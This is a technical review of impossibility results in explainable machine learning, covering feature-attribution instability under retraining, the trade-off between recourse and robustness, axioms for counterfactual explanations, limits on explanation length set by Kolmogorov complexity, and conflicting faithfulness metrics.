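To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 percent. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among those with 20 or more.

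The paper's introduction states that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of the datasets, but the survey counted a flip in any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a lower bound because testing 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is close to 10 percent. But the figure is also biased upward, because a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has hundreds of chances to cross the threshold by luck. Most of the datasets come from a benchmark collection, and a bank that has already removed redundant features may see less instability.

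The amount of instability also depends on what varies between training runs. In the main breast cancer experiment, each run also used a different split between training and test cases. When the split was held fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When the training software used no random sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Such a procedure escapes the theorem only while the data stay the same. Training on 50 different random selections of 80 percent of the cases made 45 pairs unstable again. Small neural networks trained on the same dataset had the same problem as boosted trees, with 87 percent of pairs unstable. In a control experiment, most of this instability was attributable to differences between the models and little to errors in estimating Shapley values.

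### The computer-checked proof

Caraker and colleagues formalized their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization contains 305 theorems and lemmas, most of which AI agents wrote in a single session. The central incompatibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Other results, including the ratio for gradient boosting, depend on some of 16 further axioms.

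Formalization exposed mistakes, including an early axiom which implied that within any collection of models, each correlated feature ranks first equally often. This is false for a collection of copies of one model, and Lean could derive a contradiction from the axiom. In the corrected version, only the theorems that need this balance assume it. Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but it cannot establish that the axioms describe real models. For example, the assumption that attributions are proportional to splits is only roughly true, because the attribution per split varied between models by about 35 percent for the simplest trees and 66 percent for deeper ones.

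### Averaging models and reporting ties

The proposed remedy is to give up the total ranking. The bank trains about 25 models with different random seeds, averages their attributions and reports a tie between features whose average attributions do not clearly differ. It still uses its original model for decisions. In one test on synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

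Averaging across models reduces random variation but cannot create a real difference between interchangeable features. The average of 25 models will still favour one such feature over another by chance, so ties are essential. Caraker and colleagues suggest declaring a tie when the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

Nor is 25 always enough. To bring the flip rate down to 5 percent, the number of models must be at least

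2.71 × (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the true difference in average attribution and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, Δ is only about 0.15 of σ, so the formula requires about 120. With 25 models this pair still had a flip rate of 30 percent. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50 models, but that was every model they had trained, so there was probably only one such average to compare with itself.

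Other ways to avoid the conflict also have drawbacks. A method that leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap had very low flip rates in the same synthetic test, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. Removing redundant features avoids the conflict but changes the model and some of its predictions. Switching to the version of SHAP that draws missing values from similar people does not help if the two features have equal effects on the outcome.

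### One ranking for many models

Stability in this sense requires a single ranking to describe many different models. Someone could reasonably object that if one model relies on income and another on savings, a good explanation should show that difference, and a ranking that changes after retraining is accurate. A bank deploys one particular model, whose attributions do not change until the bank replaces it.

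Caraker and colleagues accept much of this objection. They distinguish what one model has learned from what models of its kind learn from the data, and they acknowledge that the theorem describes the whole set of possible models. They reply that regulated institutions routinely retrain, audit and compare models. A bank may tell its supervisor in March that income drives its scores and in June, after retraining, that savings do. Both statements can be accurate, but the supervisor will still want to know what changed. In a simulation with 25 lending models, 43 percent of refused applicants would have had a different main reason for refusal under a different model.

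The reply works for claims about a lender's process or about the world, such as a medical study's claim about the best predictor of a disease. Such claims should survive retraining. The reply works less well for an applicant refused by one model. The applicant wants to know what that model did, and an average dominated by 24 models the bank never used could give a high rank to a feature that hardly affected the decision. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the single model's attributions with a warning that they are unstable. The same advice seems right for individual refusals.

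### Audits for proxy discrimination

The theorem has a corollary about audits. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lending model uses postcode as a proxy for race. The auditor trains or obtains one model and flags it if postcode ranks above income, which is correlated with postcode but doesn't raise the same concern. If the two features are equally important on average across training runs, the audit flags the model with probability one half. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree half the time.

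Two auditors who apply the same method to the same deployed model will still get the same ranking, apart from estimation error. The theorem is worded too broadly, because it also covers features whose importance differs moderately. By the paper's formula for flip rates, if the average difference in importance equals the variation between models, the more important feature comes first 84 percent of the time, and audits of two different models disagree only about 27 percent of the time.

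Caraker and colleagues add that with three protected attributes, each with a proxy of this kind, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight. But if postcode and income are equally important, neither order is right, and ranking them is the wrong test. It reveals little about whether the model uses postcode. The auditor could find that out with the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, varying only the postcode in inputs to the deployed model. This may miss discrimination that runs through several correlated features at once, so the auditor would also need to vary those together.

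### Attributions that point to recourse

Conflicts can also arise within a single model. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats an attribution as advice to increase features with positive numbers and decrease features with negative ones. It assumes that each person can change their features by at most a certain distance, here called their reach.

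An attribution method is "recourse sensitive" if it points each person towards a change that would achieve their goal, whenever such a change is within reach. This condition is lenient because any direction that works is acceptable, the attribution's size does not matter, and if nothing within reach would work, the attribution can be anything. A method is robust if it is continuous, meaning that the attribution changes gradually as the input does. The theorem is that for any reach, and for almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both recourse sensitive and robust.

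Their running example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a card for the Dutch railways, which rejected his photograph, and he could not work out why. Suppose an automatic check rejects a portrait if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Let t be the background's brightness minus the person's, scaled so that the check rejects values strictly between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the applicant can change t by up to 1.2.

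At t = 0.5, the applicant can lighten the background by 0.5 and reach 1. The other limit, −1, is 1.5 away and out of reach, so the attribution must be positive. At t = −0.5 the situation is reversed and the attribution must be negative. A continuous function that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must equal zero somewhere in between. Every applicant in that range has recourse, since even at t = 0 both limits are only 1 away. But an attribution of zero points in neither direction, so it doesn't help the applicant who receives it reach either limit.

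The conflict depends on the reach. If the applicant could change t by only 0.8, people near the middle would have no recourse, so the attribution could pass through zero there without failing anyone. If the reach were 2 or more, everyone could lighten the background, so a positive attribution would always work. In this check, the conflict arises only for reaches from 1 up to just under 2. To cover every reach, the general proof uses a model fitted to the person, with a stretch of refusals wide enough that people near each end can leave by only one side and narrow enough that people in the middle can leave by both. With many features, the same stretch runs along a line through the input space.

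So the theorem does not show that a given bank's model has this problem. But the shape can appear as soon as a linear model includes the square of a feature, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most decision trees and neural networks.

### How existing methods fail

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so by the theorem it must sometimes fail to give recourse. For f(t) = t², its attribution is 2t, which is zero at t = 0, although a move in either direction would raise the output. The gradient methods also returned a blank map for test portraits in which the person and the background were equally bright. LIME and SHAP gave every pixel in these portraits about the same value or none at all, and changing the pixels accordingly would brighten or darken the whole picture without adding contrast.

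Integrated gradients can mislead many people at once. Suppose the output is e^(−t²), a bell-shaped curve, and each person wants to lower it. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone well to the right of the peak can lower the output only by moving further right, but the negative attribution points left, towards the peak.

Counterfactual explanations fail in the opposite way. The nearest accepted case always shows a change that works, if one is within reach, so the advice must sometimes change abruptly between similar applicants. In the portrait example, the advice is to lighten the background at t = 0.01 and to darken it at t = −0.01. The same happens if a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle. The shortest way out is straight to the edge, so people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, and no advice at the centre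 can make the transition smooth.

### Choosing between recourse and robustness

Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first for people who want a different decision, and it is hard to disagree. Both pieces of advice in the portrait example are correct. The case for robustness is that similar people should get similar options, and that explanations are hard to trust when they change abruptly for no good reason.

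Although the jump occurs at a single point, everyone close to that point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in some models everyone is close to such a point. Keeping the attribution continuous causes a similar problem. Strictly, it may fail only the person at t = 0, but people nearby get attributions close to zero, which they will probably take to mean that brightness does not matter.

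Restricting the model can remove the conflict. If the accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted cases, every rejected person has exactly one nearest accepted case. That case changes gradually as the person's features do, and the counterfactual explanation is both robust and recourse sensitive. Linear scoring models have this property when people can change their features freely. The portrait check does not, because its accepted cases lie on both sides of the rejected ones.

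When a person can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models cause the conflict. Each feature has two possible instructions, to increase it or to decrease it. A robust method exists if and only if everyone with recourse can be given an instruction that works, or none if they already have what they want, so that groups with different instructions never touch. In the portrait example, lightening the background works for rejected portraits from −0.2 upwards and darkening it works up to 0.2, so the two groups meet wherever we draw the line between them.

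The explanation can change too. An instruction to increase the contrast would work for every rejected applicant, but contrast is a more abstract feature than brightness, and the applicant has to know how to increase it. Alternatively, the method could list every direction that works. An applicant at t = 0.1 would learn that either lightening or darkening the background would help. The list still changes suddenly just above 0.2, where darkening goes out of reach, but very similar applicants always share at least one option. Fokkema and colleagues offer both ideas as preliminary thoughts, and the list could become very long in a model with many features.

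### Nine axioms for counterfactual explanations

Each theorem so far has ruled out one combination of criteria. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) take nine criteria and identify every combination that can hold together. They consider models that classify cases using a finite number of features, each with a finite number of possible values. For every case, an explanation method returns a possibly empty collection of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values.

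Some of these explanations list values the case has, as in "if it had not been hot, we would not have gone to the beach". Others list values the case lacks, as in "if your income had been 35,000 dollars, the bank would have approved the loan". Several of the axioms suit only one of the two forms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
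| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the case has. |
| Coreness | An explanation lists only values that every case with the same decision has. |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the listed values of the case, to anything else, always changes the decision. |
| Novelty | An explanation lists only values that the case lacks. |
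| Strong validity | No case with all the listed values gets the original decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into this case changes its decision. |

The main example is a model that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The weather is hot in every case where the model chooses the beach, so "hot" is a core value for the beach. The mountains have no core value, because the two cases that lead there share nothing.

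Seven sets of axioms are incompatible, and each of them includes Success.

| Success together with | Why no method can satisfy them all |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality, Coreness | A decision such as the mountains may have no core values, which leaves only the empty explanation. |
| Feasibility, Sceptical validity | When it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the model chooses the cinema. Whether we change the weather, the hobby or both, some of the new values still lead to the cinema. |
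| Novelty, Strong validity | Suppose a bank approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor. For an applicant with just a guarantor, the only values that guarantee approval include one the applicant already has. |
| Non-triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | An explanation cannot list only values that the case has and also only values that it lacks, unless it is empty. |
| Feasibility, Weak validity | Putting a case's own values into it changes nothing. |
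| Non-triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | The two cases that lead to the mountains share no values, so they cannot share a nonempty explanation made of their own values. |
| Non-triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | In the XOR function, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same output. Between them they use every possible value, so no value is new to both. |

Feasibility conflicts with Novelty and with Weak validity almost by definition, because the axioms describe different forms of explanation. The other five conflicts depend on the model. If all of a bank's refusals share a core value, a method could satisfy Success, Non-triviality and Coreness for those refusals, although no method can do so for every decision of every model.

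Giving up Success removes all seven conflicts. A method that never returns an explanation satisfies the other eight axioms, because it produces nothing that could violate them. A more useful method returns an explanation only when a valid one exists. If it satisfies Coreness and Non-triviality, it would explain the beach by the hot weather and return nothing for the mountains. Recourse may require giving up Success anyway. Amgoud and Cooper note that if explanations may mention only features that a person can change, some people will get no explanation.

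### Which combinations remain

A companion theorem shows that every other combination consistent with the logical links between the axioms is possible. For example, Strong validity implies Weak validity, so no method can satisfy the first and violate the second. The proof needs only five methods, since at least one of them satisfies each permitted combination. Two of the five, one that never returns an answer and one that always returns the empty explanation, are useless in practice.

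The other three always give a nonempty answer. The first lists which of the case's values would have to change, but not what they should become. It satisfies Success, Non-triviality and Feasibility but none of the other six axioms. The second lists combinations of values that rule out the original decision for everybody. It satisfies every axiom except Feasibility, Coreness and Novelty. The third lists new values that would change the decision in this particular case. It satisfies Success, Non-triviality, Novelty, Weak validity and Sceptical validity.

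Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods give explanations of this last type and differ mainly in which ones they select. An explanation of this type that is right for one person can be wrong for another. For example, if it is freezing and the friend likes reading, changing the hobby to skiing changes the trip from the cinema to the mountains, but in mild weather a friend who likes skiing still goes to the cinema.

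An auditor who counts the axioms a method satisfies can also overrate the method, because it may satisfy some of them trivially. Sceptical validity, for example, concerns what happens when the case's own listed values change. An explanation made entirely of new values lists none of the case's own, so it passes automatically.

### What a full map adds

A single impossibility theorem shows that a set of criteria has to change, but not which change would be enough. Suppose a regulator wants every refused applicant to get an explanation (Success) that is nonempty (Non-triviality) and the same for all of them (Equivalence). The explanation must consist of values that the applicant lacks (Novelty) and that guarantee approval for anyone who has them (Strong validity).

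If the regulator knew only that Success, Non-triviality, Equivalence and Novelty conflict, it might give up Equivalence and let explanations differ between applicants. The remaining criteria would still be impossible to satisfy together, because Success, Novelty and Strong validity also conflict. The full list of seven conflicting sets shows that Success and Novelty are the only two of the five criteria that could be dropped on their own to make the rest compatible. Without Novelty, the bank in the table could tell every refused applicant that it approves people with both a job and a guarantor, even those who already have one of the two. Without Success, some applicants would get no explanation.

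The companion theorem also limits which combinations of axioms a developer can call impossible. If a required combination is not among the seven sets and respects the links between the axioms, some method satisfies it for every model of the kind studied. Caraker and colleagues aim at a similar classification for correlated features. They divide the options into total rankings faithful to one model and stable rankings with ties, but they cover far fewer criteria. Fokkema and colleagues have an exact answer for people who can change one feature, but not yet for people who can change several.

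The map covers only the nine axioms, not robustness, stability under retraining, or explanation length, so axioms that are compatible on the map could become impossible to satisfy together once a regulator adds one of these requirements. A method can also exist but be impractical. For a model written as a logical formula with yes-or-no features, checking whether some new values change one applicant's decision is quick. But Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding such values is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work for every model. Even checking that a combination of values rules out refusal for everybody is hard in general, because a single exception could lie anywhere among the possible applicants.

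## Why a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere

Amgoud and Cooper's axioms put no limit on the length of an explanation, but a reader needs one, and there are too few short explanations to describe every function exactly. A function of ten yes-or-no inputs gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of at most 100 bits. If each string describes at most one function, fewer than one function in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation that short. For every other function, any explanation of at most 100 bits differs from the function on at least one input.

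Most functions differ from every short explanation on far more than one input. Fewer than 2⁸³¹ functions agree with a given explanation on at least three quarters of the inputs, so all the short explanations together match fewer than 2⁹³² functions this closely, a negligible share of the total. A function picked at random therefore almost certainly disagrees with every 100-bit explanation on more than a quarter of its inputs.

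In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao claims this result for any number of inputs n and for explanations of almost 2ⁿ bits, but it fails for explanations that long. With ten yes-or-no inputs, an explanation could list 768 of the 1,024 answers and default to "no" for the rest, and it would be wrong on only about an eighth of the input combinations. The proof works for explanations of up to about 18 percent of 2ⁿ bits.

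### Description length

Models used in practice are not random functions, so a count of all functions does not show whether a particular one has a short explanation. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single function and is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the function. A program that always refuses a loan is very short, while a random function of ten inputs usually needs a program about as long as its full table of answers.

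Rao's central theorem is that an explanation must differ from the model on some input if its program is shorter than the shortest program that computes the model. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest program that does.

The idea predates Rao's theorem: Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AIs would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a tension between faithfulness and complexity, and notes that an inherently interpretable model avoids it by being its own explanation. Rao's theorem allows for this, since it limits only explanations shorter than the model's shortest description. If a network with billions of weights computes something simple, as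 it might, then a short, exact explanation exists, though it may be hard to find.

### More features and smaller errors

An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed to be slightly wrong. Rao considers models whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. One way to approximate such a model is to cut the input space into small cells and store one output for each. The number of cells needed to keep the error within δ grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of features.

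This shows that a certain length is enough, not that it is necessary. Rao's lower limit grows only in proportion to d, so it does not prove that exponential growth is unavoidable, but another count does. Let L be 1 and divide each feature's range into ten parts, which gives 10ᵈ cells. At the centre of each cell, a model can rise or fall by 0.05 from a common level, independently of the other cells. Any two different models of this kind differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be within less than 0.05 of both. Each model therefore needs its own explanation, and some of these explanations must be at least 10ᵈ bits long. That is 100 bits with two features and 10 billion with ten. Halving the permitted error multiplies the requirement by 4 with two features and by 1,024 with ten.

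These are worst cases. A linear model with ten features takes only eleven numbers to describe. Real data also tend to vary in fewer directions than they have features, and Rao shows that the exponent can then be the number of directions instead of the number of features. But even if data with 1,000 features vary in only ten directions, the worst-case explanation is still far too long for anyone to read.

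### Explaining one neighbourhood

An explanation of a single case has to fit fewer inputs, so for a given length, the best explanation of a neighbourhood is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model. Rao goes further and claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the neighbourhood's radius.

This is right for very small neighbourhoods, but only because the output hardly changes when r is at most δ/L. An explanation such as "applicants this similar all score about 60 percent" is then accurate enough, but it doesn't tell the applicant what to change. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the region into smaller ones with their own outputs, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs. The number of bits can grow exponentially with the number of features, as it does for the whole model.

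A short explanation can be accurate across a larger neighbourhood only if the model is simple there. For example, twenty slopes and a constant exactly describe a ReLU network with twenty inputs within one of its linear pieces. This description is useful to an applicant if the changes they could realistically make stay inside that piece.

### The four-way conflict

Suzuki and Wang also consider the model's task, and prove that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. Their slides give examples that have three of the four. An AI that answers "I am an AI" to every question has a short, exact explanation but performs badly. An AI whose task is to repeat the prompt performs perfectly and is easy to explain, because the task is trivial. For a capable language model, the source code and weights are a completely faithful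 explanation that nobody can read. A person reading at normal speed without sleeping would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a small model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, would take seven years.

The theorem needs exact versions of the four conditions. For an input x and correct output y, the complexity of the environment is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Performance depends on Q(y|x), the probability that the model gives to the correct output. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed rule can recover from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Interpretability requires at least that e be short. If e has |e| characters of at most L bits each (L no longer means steepness), then

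−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant, possibly negative, that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the same inequality for the environment as a whole.

The proof uses the explanation e to build a program that outputs the correct answer y. Anyone who has x and e can compute the probability of every output. A standard coding method assigns shorter codes to more probable outputs, so it can identify y with at most 4 − log₂ Q(y|x) further bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding program together produce y from x, so their total length cannot be less than C(y|x). The second logarithm in the formula counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

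Suppose the shortest description of a correct answer, given the question, is 10,000 bits, and the model gives this answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs almost 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each. Most people could read that in about a minute.

The limit is this low because a program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of the answer. A single loan decision is one bit, so the inequality puts no constraint on its explanation. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input, but this alone does not show that it must be anywhere near as long as the billions of bits in the weights.

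The inequality is stronger when applied to many decisions at once. If we treat all 1,024 inputs of a Boolean function as a single question, the shortest description of the answers is usually about 1,024 bits. A model that always gets them right therefore has no completely faithful explanation much shorter than that, up to an additive constant. This is the counting argument, extended to allow for models that make mistakes.

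Complexity that is only noise does not create a conflict either. A sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually has a description length of about 1,000 bits. The best a model can do on average is give each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and "every toss is fifty-fifty" explains that model completely. The theorem matters only if the environment contains patterns that need long descriptions and the model has learned them.

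Suzuki and Wang suspect that human language is such an environment, because programs produced poor text before large language models. They acknowledge that no calculation can confirm this. Their suspicion seems reasonable, since a model that answers questions about millions of unrelated facts must store those facts in some form, and any complete explanation of its answers must include them too.

However, the constant c depends on the rule that interprets the explanation, and this rule may include background knowledge. For example, "It gives the capital listed in the atlas" is a short explanation for a reader who has the atlas, but in the theorem the atlas is part of c. If the rule included everything an educated reader knows, c could be so far below zero that the inequality would not limit explanations of real models.

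### Errors on the inputs that matter

Complete faithfulness is an extreme standard, because an explanation fails it by getting the probability of one possible output slightly wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had already observed that researchers tended to treat faithfulness as all or nothing and to reject methods by finding counterexamples. It said that no method was likely to meet this standard soon, if at all. The theorems about length give a general reason to expect this, but they do not show how often a short explanation will be wrong in use.

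A bank's model with twenty yes-or-no fields could receive 1,048,576 different applications. If it follows a simple rule except for 1,000 arbitrary combinations, where it does the opposite, an exact description usually needs about 11,500 bits to list the exceptions. The simple rule alone might fit in 100 bits and would be wrong for fewer than one combination in a thousand.

Whether the rule is a good explanation depends on who applies. If real applicants rarely match the exceptions, the rule correctly describes nearly all the bank's decisions, but if half of them do, it is wrong about half. An auditor can estimate the rule's error rate by sampling real applications, without knowing the model's description length.

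*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on AI assurance, makes the same point about a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation of the model might fail only for combinations of measurements that no real eye could have. The article adds that the explanation stays accurate only while the model receives the same kinds of input. A new group of patients, a new sensor or someone deliberately searching for the exceptions could make it misleading.

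Rao's theorem on average error sets a minimum error for any explanation whose description length is well below the information the model's output carries about its input. An AI that repeats its prompt is a counterexample. Its output carries all the information in the prompt, which may be thousands of bits, yet a very short explanation describes the AI without error. The proof wrongly assumes that a short program cannot have highly varied outputs.

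Average error can still be unavoidable, as it is for random functions. But a trained model that predicts new cases well has learned some regularity in the data, and a short explanation may capture most of it. How much it captures has to be measured. An explanation that covers only some cases, or comes with a stated error rate of 3 percent, does not contradict any of the theorems.

### Whether the regulatory theorem adds anything

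Rao's "regulatory impossibility theorem" rules out combining unrestricted capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error, because people can understand descriptions only up to some length and the complexity of an unrestricted model can exceed that limit by any amount. As the gap grows, the explanation's error becomes significant.

The last step does not follow. Suppose a credit score equals a simple formula plus arbitrary adjustments in the ninth decimal place. The adjustments can make the model's description as long as we like, but the simple formula's error is still negligible. Rao's earlier results guarantee only that the explanation's output somewhere differs from the model's by at least the smallest possible difference between outputs. That means at least one wrong answer for a yes-or-no decision, but it sets no minimum error above zero for a score that can take any value.

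The counting argument can repair the theorem. A framework that permits every possible model also permits nearly random ones, and every short explanation of those is wrong on a large share of inputs. But this version concerns description length, not capability. A random function has a long description and is useless, while a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is short, although no computer could finish running it. The most useful models may well have long descriptions, as Suzuki and Wang suspect, but Rao's theorem does not prove that they must.

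The regulatory theorem adds little mathematically to the counting argument. It is more useful as a way to express an explanation requirement as two limits, a maximum length and a maximum error. A rule that demands "full explainability" without setting a maximum error is incomplete. If a model can't meet both limits, regulators can restrict which models are allowed, accept more error or accept longer explanations.

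This argument is hard to apply to a particular model because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin shows that there is a length beyond which nobody can prove that a particular object's shortest description is longer. A developer therefore usually cannot use this argument to prove that a model is too complex for any adequate short explanation.

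Fixing the format of the explanation makes the claim testable. If a regulator asks for a scorecard with at most five yes-or-no items and whole-number points from 0 to 10, the developer can search for the most accurate one and measure its error on real applications. If even the best scorecard gets 12 percent of the model's decisions wrong, the developer cannot meet a 5 percent error limit with that format and model. The regulator can then decide whether to allow a longer scorecard, raise the limit or require a simpler model.

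## Faithfulness scores that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

An auditor can easily measure a scorecard's error by comparing its decisions with the model's. Attributions and selected rationales don't produce decisions, so most tests of their faithfulness change part of the input and score how the model's output responds. Two such scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When they do, which explanation counts as more faithful depends on the score used.

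### Three scores

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicts. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for a rationale R in 2020:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when its input is only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better. Both also apply to an attribution if we treat its k highest-ranked features as the rationale.

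Suppose a text classifier gives a review 0.6 if it contains at least one of the words A and B, and adds 0.3 if it contains word C. A review with all three words scores 0.9. Keeping only A lowers the score to 0.6, and deleting A leaves it at 0.9, so the one-word rationale A has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Keeping only C lowers the score to 0.3, and deleting C lowers it to 0.6, so C has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so A ranks above C by sufficiency and below it by comprehensiveness. Both rankings describe the model correctly, because A alone supports more of the score than C alone, but C is the only word whose deletion lowers the score.

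The conflict arises because A and B can replace each other. If the score were a sum of separate contributions, the two measures would always agree, because keeping only R would preserve the same contribution that deleting R removes.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to an attribution φ:

infidelity(φ) = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. In the example, the Shapley values are 0.3 for each word, and a rival attribution gives 0 to A and B and 0.3 to C. When the change deletes one random word, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06 and the rival has 0. When it deletes two, the Shapley values still have 0.06 but the rival has 0.12, so the ranking reverses under the same formula.

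### One model with three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in strictly opposite orders. It proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, and that a single model is enough to show this.

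The model has four features, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the full input scores 20. Deleting features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only features 1 and 2 present, the score is 1. It is 7 with only features 2 and 3, 6 with only features 3 and 4, and 5 with only features 1 and 4. Infidelity is computed from single deletions, and each attribution's rationale is its two highest-valued features.

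| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two measures because features 1 and 2 raise the score very little without the other two features. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on an unusual model.

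Infidelity can conflict with the other two even when the score is a plain sum. Suppose two features contribute 5 and 4 points. The attribution (4.4, 4.6) is close to both values but ranks the features in the wrong order. The attribution (20, 0) ranks them correctly, though its values are far off.

### The choices inside a score

To find where the scores differ, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three parts, which together form a faithfulness specification. The first part determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, the second how to judge the model's response to each, and the third how to combine the judgments into one number. For comprehensiveness, the only altered input is the text without the rationale, and the judgment is the drop in the model's score, so there is nothing to combine.

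Under the scheme, the choice of altered inputs cannot depend on further queries to the model, and the judgment can use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. A reconstruction must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original measure does. Eight published measures, which fall into three families, meet these requirements.

| Family | Measure | What changes in the input | What counts as faithful |
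|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the size of each drop |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features go to baseline | Summed attributions correlate with the drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The rationale is deleted | A large drop |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | More and more top features are replaced | A large average drop |
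| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Top features receive noise | A large change in either direction |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only the rationale stays | A score that stays high |
| Retained support | Insertion | Top features return to a blurred image | A high average score |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | The other features receive noise | Little change |

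Measures within a family can also give conflicting results. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves its faithfulness correlation unchanged but can make its infidelity much worse. The list also omits tests that retrain the model and a check that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, which measures how close an attribution comes to completeness. Shapley values pass that check automatically.

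### Rival concepts, different specifications or bad measurement

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might disagree. The people who design the measures might have different concepts of faithfulness. For example, one might think an explanation must match the network's internal computation, while another cares only about the network's outputs. The designers might instead share a concept but specify it differently, or they might be trying to measure the same quantity and making different errors.

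The eight measures seem to specify different properties, although they all judge an explanation by the model's scores on original and altered inputs, which suggests a shared concept. The reconstructions reproduce each measure exactly, so the differences come from the quantities being measured, not from estimation error. Even without the reconstructions, a rationale can't be judged accurate until someone specifies what it claims. A rationale that picks out two words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. People have to choose between these claims based on the explanation's purpose, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for American credit notices.

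The argument from the reconstructions is weaker than it looks. The table could not have included measures that inspect the internal computation, as some scores for circuits do, so it cannot show that nobody holds a rival concept. A measure can also have an exact formula and still fail to measure what it is meant to, just as a faulty thermometer can give a definite reading that is not the temperature.

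The argument from unstated claims is stronger, and the example with words A, B and C supports it. We know exactly how that classifier works, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree even if we suppose that its designers trained it on texts of every length, so that single words are normal inputs. Some disagreement would therefore remain with perfect measurement, but only experiments can show how much of the disagreement seen in practice is of this kind.

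### Disagreement on images and tables

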